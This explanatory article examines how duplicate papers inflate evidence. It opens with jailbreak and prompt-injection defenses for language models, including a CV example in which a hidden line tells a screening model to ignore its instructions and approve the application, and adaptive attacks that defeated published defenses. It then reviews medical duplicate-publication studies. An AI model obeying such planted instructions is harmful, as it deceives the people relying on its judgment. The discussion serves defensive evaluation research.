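# How duplicate and fragmented papers distort the evidence on defenses against LLM attacks

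## What are LLM attack defenses, and how is the evidence on them built up?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. LLMs run chatbots and agents, which are programs that let a model read email, browse websites or operate other software for a user. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to keep to the user's task. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training, and a defense is any measure meant to stop such attacks.

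Most of what outsiders know about these defenses comes from research papers. Readers tend to trust a method more when many papers support it, which is reasonable as long as the papers report separate investigations. But sometimes one project produces several papers, or different projects rely on the same data and tests.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a tutoring chatbot to refuse to write homework essays, a pupil who finds a wording that gets it to write one has jailbroken it.

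In prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example from recruiting. A recruiter's software uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system, but the model reads the line along with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

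This happens because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for LLMs.

Terms vary a little between authors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" and uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that a third party plants. Papers on defenses often shorten "indirect prompt injection" to "prompt injection".

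### The main families of defense

Prompting defenses add or rearrange the text around an input, for instance by marking which parts come from outside sources or by repeating the user's task after those parts. Training defenses train the model further on examples of attacks and good responses to them. Filters are separate from the main model, often smaller models themselves, and screen its inputs or outputs. Action limits restrict what an agent can do without changing the model, for instance by blocking access to sensitive tools while the agent reads email from strangers.

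Other authors group defenses differently. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sorts them by the stage at which they act, so it separates input filters from output filters. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", computer-security researchers' name for a kind of survey.) The choice of grouping matters because "this kind of defense works" means something different under each scheme.

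### How a typical defense paper works

Researchers usually test a defense by choosing a model, a set of attacks and a grader that decides whether each attack worked. They report the attack success rate with and without the defense. This rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, so a lower rate means a better defense.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) follows this plan to test a new training defense against prompt injection. The team applied their own method and rival methods to separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. One of their test sets, SEP, contains about 9,100 text tasks, each with a planted instruction. Another, AgentDojo, simulates an agent with tools and supplied 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds if the agent calls the malicious tool. SEP's official grader searches the reply for a telltale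 string, but the team found it unreliable, so they asked two other language models to judge each suspicious reply three times and counted a success only when all six answers were yes. The strongest attack in the paper succeeded 97.9% of the time against the undefended model and 9.0% of the time against the model with the new defense.

A good paper also measures how well the agent still does its tasks with the defense in place. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAISED* that an agent that stops using its tools will resist attacks but also fail its user. In their AgentDojo test with Google's Gemma model, their defense cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of user tasks completed rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack and fell by one percentage point without attacks.

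The choice of grader can change the measured attack success rate as much as a defense does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight attacks on three models and graded the results in three ways. Average attack success was 68.3% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 20.0% under a trained classifier, and 26.8% under a language model with written scoring rules. For one family of attacks, the rate was 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by the scoring rules, because many replies neither refused nor answered. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 comparison of safeguards, the grading model refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those 240 replies as failed attacks would have made each defense look 7 to 9 points better.

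The reported success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. A paper that allows one attempt per request can therefore report a much lower rate than a paper that allows 90, even for the same model.

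### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it. Dhouib and colleagues report using static attacks, chosen without regard to the model under test.

The distinction matters in security because attackers choose where to strike. A drug trial can measure the effect on the average patient, but a defense has to hold against the worst attack an opponent can find. Security researchers have long assumed that the opponent knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to 12 published defenses. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

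In Peng and colleagues' tests, an older training defense, Meta-SecAlign, worked much better against static attacks than against the strongest adaptive one. On SEP's tasks, it cut the success rate of static attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but that of the strongest adaptive attack only from 97.9% to 94.0%. A simpler adaptive attack succeeded just 5.5% of the time, less often than the static ones, so an adaptive test guarantees little unless the attacker made a serious effort. Peng and colleagues were promoting a competitor to Meta-SecAlign, which is a reason to treat these numbers with some care. On AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded about as often against the old defense (5.5%) as against the new one (4.7%). That test involves tools and different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but those two figures alone would not have revealed the gap between 94.0% and 9.0%.

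### From single papers to a body of evidence

To combine papers, a reviewer first needs a common measure of how much a treatment or defense changes the outcome, called an effect size. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, use the drop in attack success rate in percentage points. In their provisional results, a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests cut the rate on one small model from 50% to 10%, a drop of 40 points. RAISED's drop on AgentDojo was nearly the same, at 38.5 points. The two results look quite different as ratios, since the reminder left the attack success rate at a fifth of its old level and RAISED left it at about a fortieth. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 10* of the *Cochrane Handbook*, a manual for reviewers in medicine, generally recommend ratios for combining studies because ratios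 tend to vary less from one study to the next.

Each effect size also needs a measure of its uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a success rate p from n independent attempts, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a 74% attack success rate without any defense, with an interval from 69% to 79%, which is the width this formula gives for 300 attempts. Five of the seven safeguards compared left the success rate inside this interval, which is little evidence of any benefit. A separate guard model cut the success rate to 3%.

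Small tests produce wide confidence intervals. When Niloy and Rahaman tested one defense, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 20 without it. The defense seemed to make the model more vulnerable, but they rightly call the difference too small to support a strong claim. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in attack success rate runs from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 41.

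Medicine has the most developed routine for putting such results together. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, part of a widely adopted guideline for reporting reviews, define a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to collect and synthesize the studies on a clearly formulated question. It may or may not include a meta-analysis, a statistical average of effect sizes from several studies. The result of the averaging is the pooled estimate:

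pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect size from study i and Wᵢ is its weight. The most common weight is 1/SEᵢ², where the standard error SEᵢ is the typical size of the chance error in Yᵢ, so more precise studies count for more. Suppose one study finds that a defense lowers attack success by 40 points, with a standard error of 10, and another finds 20 points, with a standard error of 5. Their weights are 0.01 and 0.04, so the pooled estimate is 24 points, closer to the more precise result. The simplest version assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect, and gives a pooled standard error of 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, which is smaller than that of either study. Other versions allow the true effect to differ between studies, and usually give wider confidence intervals.

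### Studies, reports and independence

Page and colleagues distinguish between a study and a report. A study is one investigation with its data. A report is a document about that study, such as a journal article, a conference abstract or a preprint (a paper that its authors post online before or without journal publication). One study can have several reports. For example, SecOPD is available as a preprint, and EMNLP 2026, a major conference on language processing, has accepted it. These two versions count as two reports of one study.

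Titles don't reliably show which reports belong together. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) surveyed attacks and defenses in *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*. According to the reference list of *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a later survey, the July 2026 version of their work has a new title beginning *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. Changing the title isn't improper, but someone who finds the old title in one place and the new one in another could easily record the survey as two entries.

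Standard meta-analysis assumes its effect sizes are independent, meaning their errors have no common source. If one study overestimates an effect by chance and another underestimates it, averaging cancels part of the error. Errors with a shared cause do not cancel in this way. *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery* (Abbas-Aghababazadeh, Xu and Haibe-Kains, 2023) lists several such causes, including duplicated data, a control group used in two comparisons, and results from the same research group. *Meta-evaluation of meta-analysis*, a guide for biologists, warns that the typical consequence is a false finding of statistical significance and that many authors make no correction. In studies of LLM defenses, shared errors could also come from a common test set, a grader with a consistent flaw, or the same underlying model.

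Surveys of LLM defenses mostly do not use the formula. They sort papers into families and describe them one after another, as *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) does, or set them side by side in a table. No meta-analysis seems to pool effect sizes across defense papers. Hong and colleagues complain that papers differ in their definitions of a threat, their data and their measures of success, often too much for a fair comparison, and propose a common testing platform instead. An average over such different results would mean little.

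Comparing results without averaging them also assumes that they are independent. A reader who runs down a table and notes that nearly every row reports a lower attack success rate is informally doing what statisticians call vote counting, in which each result counts as one vote for or against an effect. The table has no column showing whether those results are independent.

RAISED and SecOPD would fill two rows. They come from different teams, mostly in France and California, and use different models and training procedures. But they share nearly the same central idea, which is to train the model to respond to a text with planted instructions as it would have responded to the clean text. Both teams also tested on AgentDojo. Two papers like these probably provide more information than one paper but less than two unrelated ones. Likewise, thirty papers reporting that a kind of defense works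 may amount to fewer than thirty separate findings.

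## When is it a problem to publish one project as several papers?

Thirty papers can contain fewer than thirty findings, partly because a team may publish the same project more than once. *Overlapping Publications*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines duplicate publication as a paper that overlaps substantially with an earlier one "without clear, visible reference to the previous publication". The committee worries that readers will count the same data twice or give one study too much weight. Some researchers use the term for any paper that substantially repeats another, and call the duplicate covert if it does not mention the overlap. Fragmented publication, or salami slicing, means splitting one project into several papers that each add little.

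### Six patterns of duplication

Von Elm, Poglia and colleagues (2004) give the most detailed classification of duplicate papers in *Different patterns of duplicate publication*. They started from 141 systematic reviews on anesthesia and pain relief. In 56 of these, the reviewers reported finding duplicates. The 56 reviews included 1,131 main articles and excluded 103 duplicates, which repeated 78 of the main articles. Most of the 78 had appeared twice, but two had appeared five times.

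The team compared the sample (the people studied) and the outcomes (what the researchers measured) in each duplicate with those in its main article, and found six patterns. In *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* (2014), Choi, Song and colleagues later applied the scheme to 86 meta-analyses and found examples of four of the patterns.

| Pattern | Duplicates in von Elm and colleagues' sample | Example from Choi and colleagues: people in the main article and the duplicate |
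|---|---|---|
| Same sample, same outcomes | 21 | 45 and 45 |
| Same samples and outcomes, combined from several articles | 16 | none |
| Same sample, different outcomes | 24 | 296 and 197 |
| Larger sample, same outcomes | 11 | 100 and 202 |
| Smaller sample, same outcomes | 11 | 394 and 85 |
| Different sample, different outcomes | 20 | none |

Simple copies made up only a fifth of the duplicates. The largest group reported new outcomes for the same people, which is the usual meaning of salami slicing. Choi and colleagues' example fits loosely, since the two articles drew on one sample but reported on different numbers of people. When a team adds patients and publishes the same outcomes again, Choi and colleagues call it "imalas", or salami spelled backwards. A duplicate with a smaller sample often reports one part of a trial run at several hospitals. A reader who sees 394 patients in one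 article and 85 in another has little reason to suspect that the two groups overlap.

Author names are also a poor guide to whether two papers are duplicates. In 64% of von Elm and colleagues' duplicates, the author list differed partly or completely from the main article's. One of the six Korean pairs had no author in common, and Choi and colleagues recognized it by its matching sample, methods, outcome and university department. *Duplicate publications of the same trial* (2007), a Prescrire International editorial about von Elm and colleagues' study, reports that 44 of the 103 duplicates reached a different conclusion from the original. A reader could therefore mistake one study for two that disagree.

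Of the 103 duplicates, 65 were covert, or 5.3% of all 1,234 articles (main articles and duplicates together). This is a poor estimate for medicine as a whole, because the team looked only at reviews whose authors had found duplicates, which raises the rate, and could not count duplicates that the reviewers had missed, which lowers it. Choi and colleagues found a rate of just 0.5%, but they studied articles included in a meta-analysis, after the reviewers had removed any duplicates they noticed.

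### Replication, plagiarism, simultaneous discovery and publication bias

Duplication is easy to confuse with replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data to check its result. A replication adds a second piece of evidence even when its question, method and answer match the original's, because the new data have their own chance errors. A covert duplicate does harm because readers mistake it for a replication and believe that a second study has confirmed the first, when only one study was done.

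Plagiarism, which means presenting someone else's work as one's own, mainly gives credit to the wrong people, while duplication can cause the same results to be counted more than once. A team that reuses its own background section in papers on two different experiments has not duplicated any results. *Assessment of Duplicate Publication of Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* counts an article as a duplicate only if it repeats at least one outcome and does not mention its relationship to the main article. It treats similar wording only as a clue. Some authors also reword a whole paper but report the same results. Choi and colleagues note that the pair with no shared author might be plagiarism, but a meta-analysis that included both papers would count the same patients twice either way.

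RAISED and SecOPD, the two training defenses with nearly the same central idea, may be a recent case of simultaneous discovery, in which separate teams arrive at the same idea at about the same time. The second paper adds few new ideas, but it does add evidence, because each team ran its own experiments.

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish statistically significant results more readily than others. It hides unfavorable results, while duplication adds copies of results that are already visible. The two can reinforce each other, and Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which studies with significant results were more likely to lead to several publications. Suppose researchers run ten studies of a defense, and it works in five. If three of the failures stay unpublished and two of the successes are published twice, readers will find seven papers in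 favor of the defense and two against.

### The case for several papers

Publishing several papers from one project is often the right choice. Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026), in *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, criticize salami slicing in cancer research but also defend many projects that produce several papers. A large trial may measure survival, side effects, quality of life and the biology of the tumor, and a single article on all of these could bury the main result. Chau and colleagues cite an analysis of 191 randomized trials in leading journals, 46% of which led to further papers within five years. These trials produced 475 further papers in total, 51 of them from one trial. The editorial recommends "one coherent scientific question per transparently linked report" rather than one paper per study.

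Its main example is RAPIDO, a trial with 920 rectal cancer patients. One group had a short course of radiotherapy and then chemotherapy before surgery. The other had the standard treatment, a longer course of radiotherapy together with chemotherapy, also before surgery. Chau and colleagues list six papers from the trial. The main one compared how often the treatments failed. The others covered:

- whether patients could complete the treatment safely;
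- whether the hospitals' MRI scans met the trial's requirements;
- what happened to patients whose tumors had disappeared by the time of surgery;
- quality of life and late side effects;
- failures at or near the original site after five years.

A later report on the same trial can show a difference that was not apparent earlier, as the five-year paper did. At three years, the two groups had similar rates of failure at or near the original site. *Locoregional Failure During and After Short-course Radiotherapy Followed by Chemotherapy and Surgery* (Dijkstra, Nilsson and colleagues, 2023) followed the patients for a median of 5.6 years, by which time the cancer had returned in that area in 10% of patients who had surgery after the new treatment and 6% of those who had it after the standard one. The new treatment was still better at preventing spread to other parts of the body. These results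 changed practice in at least one place. *Total neoadjuvant therapy for locally advanced rectal cancer* describes a group of clinicians who had adopted the RAPIDO schedule but came to prefer a different one from 2024, after the five-year results appeared.

All six papers are still about one trial, so RAPIDO provides only one randomized comparison for someone who wants to know whether the new treatment prevents spread. Some of RAPIDO's own investigators distinguish reanalyzing the trial from gathering separate evidence in a July 2026 letter about the extra recurrences, *Explaining increased locoregional failure following total neoadjuvant treatment in RAPIDO* (Nilsson, Prata and colleagues, 2026). They first discuss a further analysis of the trial's patients, which found the increase among Dutch patients but not Swedish ones, and suggest that differences in surgery were the cause. More analysis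 of the same patients can suggest such an explanation, but it can't show that the trial's result holds for anyone else. For that, they turn to other patients, including 437 in a Swedish study called LARCT-US, who received a shortened version of the treatment and had a recurrence rate of 6%. That is separate evidence, although LARCT-US was not randomized and two of the people who wrote the letter had also worked on it.

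### Three tests

Chau and colleagues' criteria lead to three tests that a reader can apply to any pair of papers from one project.

One way to check whether two papers address distinct questions is to ask whether a reader could know one paper's answer without knowing the other's. RAPIDO's papers on cancer spread and quality of life easily pass this test. Two papers fail it if they both test whether a filter lowers the attack success rate on the same model and with the same attacks.

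**Is there new data or a new method?** The new material could be a longer follow-up, more participants or a different analysis. Chau and colleagues give the example of researchers re-examining old tissue samples with a new sequencing technique. Reusing data passes this test if the new method can reveal something the old one could not. ICMJE similarly says that papers based on the same data set should add substantially to each other and cite the earlier work.

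**Is the link disclosed?** The later paper should name the earlier one and explain which data they share. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) says that authors who divide a study must show exactly how the data in the papers are related. ORI does not accept submitting both papers at the same time as an excuse for failing to do this. In medicine, a trial's registration number helps readers connect its papers, but papers on LLM defenses have no standard equivalent.

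For readers who count papers, disclosure matters most, because they can allow for an overlap they know about, even when the second paper adds almost nothing. For example, 13 of the 78 repeated articles in von Elm and colleagues' sample had been republished in another language, which is acceptable. But according to Prescrire International, only one of the translations stated that it was not the original.

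A paper that passes all three tests is worth publishing, but it does not necessarily count as fully independent evidence. RAPIDO's papers, for example, pass all three tests but draw on the same patients.

### Four cases from AI research

A team can post a preprint about a new filter, present it at a workshop and then publish it at a conference without breaking the rules, even if the later versions address the same question and contain no new data. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, accepts work that has already appeared at a workshop or as a preprint, according to the policy quoted in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS 2026, another large conference, also lets authors submit to a workshop at the same time if the workshop does not formally publish its papers. ICMJE allows preprints but expects authors to update them with a pointer to the published article.

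Many computer scientists have not added that pointer. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017. About 66% had come out elsewhere under the same title and 11% under a different one, but only 28.7% of the preprints had an online record that identified the published version. Nearly half of all the preprints had therefore come out elsewhere without any sign of it in their records. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (Kim, 2018) excluded preprints from its analysis of the DBLP bibliography, partly because DBLP often lists a preprint and its journal version separately. Someone who counts search results could count the filter two or three times, even though nobody did anything wrong.

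Journal extensions raise a similar problem. Kim cites a survey of 200 computer science papers in which about 26% of the conference papers later appeared in a journal, extended or simply republished. Medical conventions fit this practice badly. In *Duplicates in systematic reviews*, Qi, Bai and colleagues (2013) consider it normal for a full article to follow a conference abstract but unethical to publish two full articles on one study. But in computer science, a conference paper is usually a full, peer-reviewed article.

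Computer science publishers therefore ask how much of the journal version is new. ACM's policy, *Prior Publication and Simultaneous Submissions*, generally requires at least 25% new material and notice to the editor. Offutt and Hierons (2016), the editors of a software-testing journal, required at least 30% and did not let authors simply combine several conference papers, which is the second pattern in the table above. In 2017, the IEEE Communications Society told editors of one of its journals that authors could copy text and figures exactly from their conference papers if the two papers differed significantly overall. It also asked for at least a slightly different title, which makes the two papers harder to match.

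These rules concern novelty and don't prevent double counting. Suppose a journal paper repeats all seven experiments from its conference version and adds three more. It has 30% new material, but a reader who adds up the results in both papers will count seventeen experiments instead of ten.

Testing an existing defense on a newer model has a stronger justification. A defense that works on one model may fail on the next, and the team has to collect new data to find out. Such a paper resembles RAPIDO's five-year follow-up, and passes all three tests if it cites the earlier work. If it also reprints the old results, readers should count only the new ones. Changing the defense would strengthen the case. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), for instance, randomly varies the position of the planted instructions in its training examples and takes the example answers from an earlier version of the same model.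 A team that added such features to an older defense would have a good reason to test it again. But if the team reuses its old attacks and grader, the second paper adds less than a test by another team using its own attacks and grader.

The last case is a system with two parts, a detector that looks for planted instructions and extra training that teaches the model to ignore them. Separate papers make sense if the team tests each part alone, since some developers may want only one of them. They are a problem when both report results for the whole system. If attacks succeed 40% of the time without a defense and 5% with both parts, a reader of the two papers might credit the detector with a 35-point drop and the training with another 35, although nobody has measured either part alone.

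Wagstaff and colleagues looked for four kinds of overlap at AAAI-26, including papers on closely related parts of one system. Both NeurIPS 2026 and ICML 2026, a third large conference, treat other submissions by overlapping authors as prior work and may reject a paper that adds too little to them. To satisfy the three tests, each paper should measure its own part separately and cite the other. Even then, the results may not be fully independent. If both papers use the same test of the undefended model as a baseline, and attacks happened to succeed unusually often in that test, both parts will look more effective than they are.

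## How much have duplicate papers inflated results in medicine?

In a 1997 study of one drug, duplicate papers made the drug look 23% more effective than the original papers did. That figure is often quoted, and Chau and colleagues still called the study a landmark in September 2026. Researchers studying other treatments found smaller changes, no change, or a change in the opposite direction.

### The ondansetron study

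Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) were reviewing the evidence on ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting, which are common after surgery, when they noticed that one large trial had been published three times. For *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, they searched for every full report of a randomized trial of the drug in surgery. They found 84 from 1991 to September 1996, in which 11,980 patients had received ondansetron.

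Nine trials accounted for 23 of these reports, nine originals and 14 duplicates. The duplicates repeated data from 3,335 patients given ondansetron, or 28% of the published total. Without the duplicates, there were 70 trials and 8,645 patients given the drug. A reader who treated every report as a separate trial would have counted 20% too many trials and 39% too many patients.

No duplicate had a clear cross-reference to its original. One preliminary report announced a full paper, but the full paper didn't mention the preliminary one. Two other papers cited the matching report without stating that both covered the same patients.

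Other differences also made the copies harder to spot. For four of the nine trials, the original and the copy shared no authors. One trial was published in two languages. Some copies gave different patient numbers, and one gave a different split between men and women. Investigators from one large trial also published four reports on parts of it. Three described a different anesthetic from the one in the main report, one added a group on another dose, and another mixed patients from an earlier duplicate with new ones.

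To confirm its suspicions, the team wrote to the authors, who acknowledged that five trials had been duplicated. The manufacturer confirmed a sixth, but its list of ondansetron trials did not separate originals from copies. For two trials whose authors never replied, the team had to rely on identical results. A standard textbook and a widely cited review of the drug had both cited originals and their duplicates without noticing.

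### From 6.4 patients to 4.9

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on the comparison with the most duplication, which was a 4 mg dose into a vein against a placebo, to prevent vomiting in the first 24 hours. They expressed the benefit as the number needed to treat (NNT). This is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit who would not have done so on the placebo:

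NNT = 1 / (share free of vomiting on the drug − share free of vomiting on the placebo)

Suppose 60% of patients avoid vomiting with the drug and 40% with the placebo. The difference is 20 percentage points, or one in five, so doctors must treat five patients to prevent vomiting in one of them. The number needed to treat (NNT) is therefore five, and a lower NNT means a more effective drug.

| Reports included | Number of reports | NNT | 95% confidence interval |
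|---|---|---|---|
| Trials published only once | 16 | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
| Originals of the trials published again | 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| Duplicates of those three trials | 6 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| Everything as published | 25 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

The 23% is the fall in the NNT, from 6.4 to 4.9, when the duplicates are added to the originals. That was enough to affect the verdict on the drug, because an NNT of 4.9 just met the standard for a clinically relevant effect that the team had set in advance, and 6.4 did not.

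The NNT fell because the trials that appeared more than once had much better results than the trials that appeared only once. If the three repeated trials had produced average results, the patient count would have been just as wrong, but the NNT would have stayed near 6.4. The copies showed even better results than the originals, perhaps because investigators were keener to publish separately when their own hospital had good results.

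The duplicates also narrowed the confidence interval without adding any patients. Tramèr and colleagues worried that duplicates could make a treatment look safer than it is. If none of 8,645 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 2,900. If duplicates raise the count to 11,980, that limit would appear to be about 1 in 4,000.

### Other drugs with repeated trials

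An earlier study, *Multiple publication of reports of drug trials* (Gøtzsche, 1989), examined 44 multiple publications of 31 trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. In 14 of the trials, the reports had important discrepancies, such as in the number of side effects or of measures of benefit. In three articles, the conclusion had become more favorable to the new drug over time. Gøtzsche did not calculate the effect on a pooled estimate, but these cases show that a second paper can present results from the same patients more favorably.

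Huston and Moher, in *How many redundant publications does it take*, found more than a dozen reports of two large trials of risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia. The reports often had different authors and did not refer to the larger study. Many came from single hospitals or groups of hospitals that had taken part. Huston and Moher pointed out that such reports also make results look more consistent than they are, because a reader sees a dozen papers that seem to agree.

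*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) compared 24 trials of eight drugs in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with journal articles. One risperidone trial, run in the United States and Canada, appeared as two articles, one for each country, as if each were a separate successful trial. According to the FDA, 16 of the 24 trials had clearly succeeded, but the journals presented 21 trials, all of them successful.

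The split added a success to the count but apparently barely changed the average effect size. The published trials averaged 0.47 in the FDA's data and 0.48 in the journals. These averages cover all eight drugs, however, so they could hide a larger change for risperidone alone. The more serious distortion came from the absence of four trials from the journals, since their average effect size was only 0.23.

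### Three more attempts to measure the effect

Choi and colleagues found duplicates in 6 of 86 Korean meta-analyses, but could obtain the full data for only two. In one, including the duplicate raised the average effect size by about 7%, from 2.01 to 2.14. This duplicate was the article that shared no author with its original. Oddly, the confidence interval also widened, from 1.86–2.16 to 1.62–2.66, so the increase is small compared with the uncertainty. In the other meta-analysis, the average did not change.

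Duplication also raised the fail-safe number, which is an estimate of how many unseen studies with no effect it would take to overturn a result. It rose from 203.6 to 209.1 in the first meta-analysis and from 14.7 to 17.5 in the second. The second result therefore looked sturdier with the duplicate included, even though the average was the same.

*Evidence b(i)ased medicine* (Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues, 2003) was a larger test, based on 42 trials of five antidepressants that drug companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator. Half of these trials had contributed to at least two publications each, and three had contributed to five. For each drug, the team calculated one average from the published articles without any duplicates and another that included the duplicates a reader probably could not have recognized. The two averages differed little, and the team saw "no indication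 of any major bias due to multiple publication".

This may be because many of the companies' repeat publications pooled several trials in different combinations, so they probably mixed strong results with weak ones. In the ondansetron literature, by contrast, the repeated trials were unusually favorable.

The published antidepressant results were still inflated, but mainly because most articles gave only an analysis that left out patients who had dropped out or whom the investigators could not assess. In the most extreme case, the published advantage over placebo was 51 percentage points, while an analysis that counted the missing patients as treatment failures showed no advantage.

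In the newest measurement, duplicates lowered the average. *New world of big data* (2024) re-examined *Cumulative Incidence of Venous Thromboembolic Events In-Hospital*, a meta-analysis of how many patients develop a blood clot in a vein within 30 days of weight-loss surgery. According to the meta-analysis, 28 of the 69 studies that reported this used North American registries, which are large databases of operations. Many patients therefore appeared in several studies. The meta-analysis left heavily overlapping studies out of its main analysis. Putting them back lowered the estimated clot rate by 0.15 percentage points, or 22%, which implies a fall from roughly 0.7% to 0.5%. Among studies of mainly keyhole surgery, the error was 8%.

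Here the duplicates made an operation look safer than it was. The size of the error is uncertain, because the original authors verified the overlap for only 18% of the studies the team had marked as containing duplicated data. Unlike in the ondansetron trials, most of the overlap came from studies that used the same databases, which can happen even if nobody publishes the same paper twice.

### How common are duplicates?

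Published rates of duplication range from below 1% to more than 40%. Choi and colleagues collected many of these rates. The table also includes the ondansetron figure and one from *Role of steroid minimization in the tacrolimus-based immunosuppressive regimen*, a review of drug trials in liver transplantation.

| What researchers checked | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| Articles already included in Korean meta-analyses | 6 of 1,194 (0.5%) |
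| Articles in the journal *Radiology* | 2 of 362 (0.6%) |
| Plastic surgery articles | 4 of 431 (0.9%) |
| Ear, nose and throat articles, larger study | 443 of 24,353 (1.8%) |
| Articles in Korean medical journals | 27 of 455 (5.9%) |
| Articles in a bone and joint surgery journal | 26 of 343 (7.6%) |
| Ear, nose and throat articles, smaller study | 42 of 492 (8.5%) |
| Ondansetron trials | 14 of 84 (17%) |
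| Trials of anti-inflammatory drugs | 44 of 244 (18%) |
| Liver transplant papers eligible for the review | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Differences between specialties explain only part of this range. In the two studies of ear, nose and throat medicine, one rate is almost five times the other. Definitions and methods also vary. Some researchers count any overlap, while others count only near-complete copies. Screening titles and abstracts will miss copies like those of the ondansetron trials, which the Oxford team identified by comparing data and writing to authors.

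The choice of papers affects the measured rate at least as much. The highest rates come from attempts to gather every trial of one type of treatment, which bring together originals and their copies. A sample from a single journal may include only one version because the other was published elsewhere. The stage of the review also matters, since the 43% was measured before reviewers removed duplicates and the 0.5% afterward.

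Commercial interests may raise the rate of duplicate publication in drug research. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the manufacturer had sponsored all nine repeated ondansetron trials. Of the 23 reports on those trials, 43% appeared in journal supplements, compared with 18% of the reports on trials published once.

### Duplicates that reviewers miss

Duplicates can distort a meta-analysis only if its authors fail to remove them. In *Overstating the evidence*, Senn (2009) found such failures in leading medical journals. One meta-analysis of inhaled drugs for lung disease included both a trial and an earlier meta-analysis containing that trial. Senn had advised the maker of one of these drugs, but anyone can check the overlap in the published papers. He did not estimate how common such mistakes are, but said examples had not been hard to find.

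Double counting still occurs. In September 2026, the journal *PLOS One* retracted a 2024 meta-analysis of treatments for depression. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2026), three of the five studies in the analysis covered the same 1,522 patients. One paper reported the main results, another the cost-effectiveness of the treatments, and the third a longer follow-up. The papers addressed distinct questions, and two named the trial in their titles. The reviewers were at fault for counting them as three studies. The editors warned that this could make the findings look too precise and give one group of patients too much weight, but they did not publish a corrected average.

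Other copies are much harder to recognize. *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Anxiety, Depressive Symptoms and Psychological Distress* (Barboza, Santiago-Mijangos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of a psychological treatment for women with breast cancer. One paper reported a trial of 74 women in Japan, and a second reported a trial of 84 women in China. Many averages and standard deviations in the two papers matched to two decimal places, including every value for two of the questionnaires. At least one earlier review had counted the papers as independent trials. Barboza and colleagues call the second paper only a suspected duplicate, because they did not contact the authors or journals.

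### How far does the 23% apply?

The ondansetron study is strong evidence that duplicates can change a medical conclusion, but weak evidence of how much they change results elsewhere, because its calculation depends on three repeated trials of one dose of one drug. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes none of the copies. Melander and colleagues assumed a more careful reader who would remove the obvious ones, which may be another reason they found so little bias.

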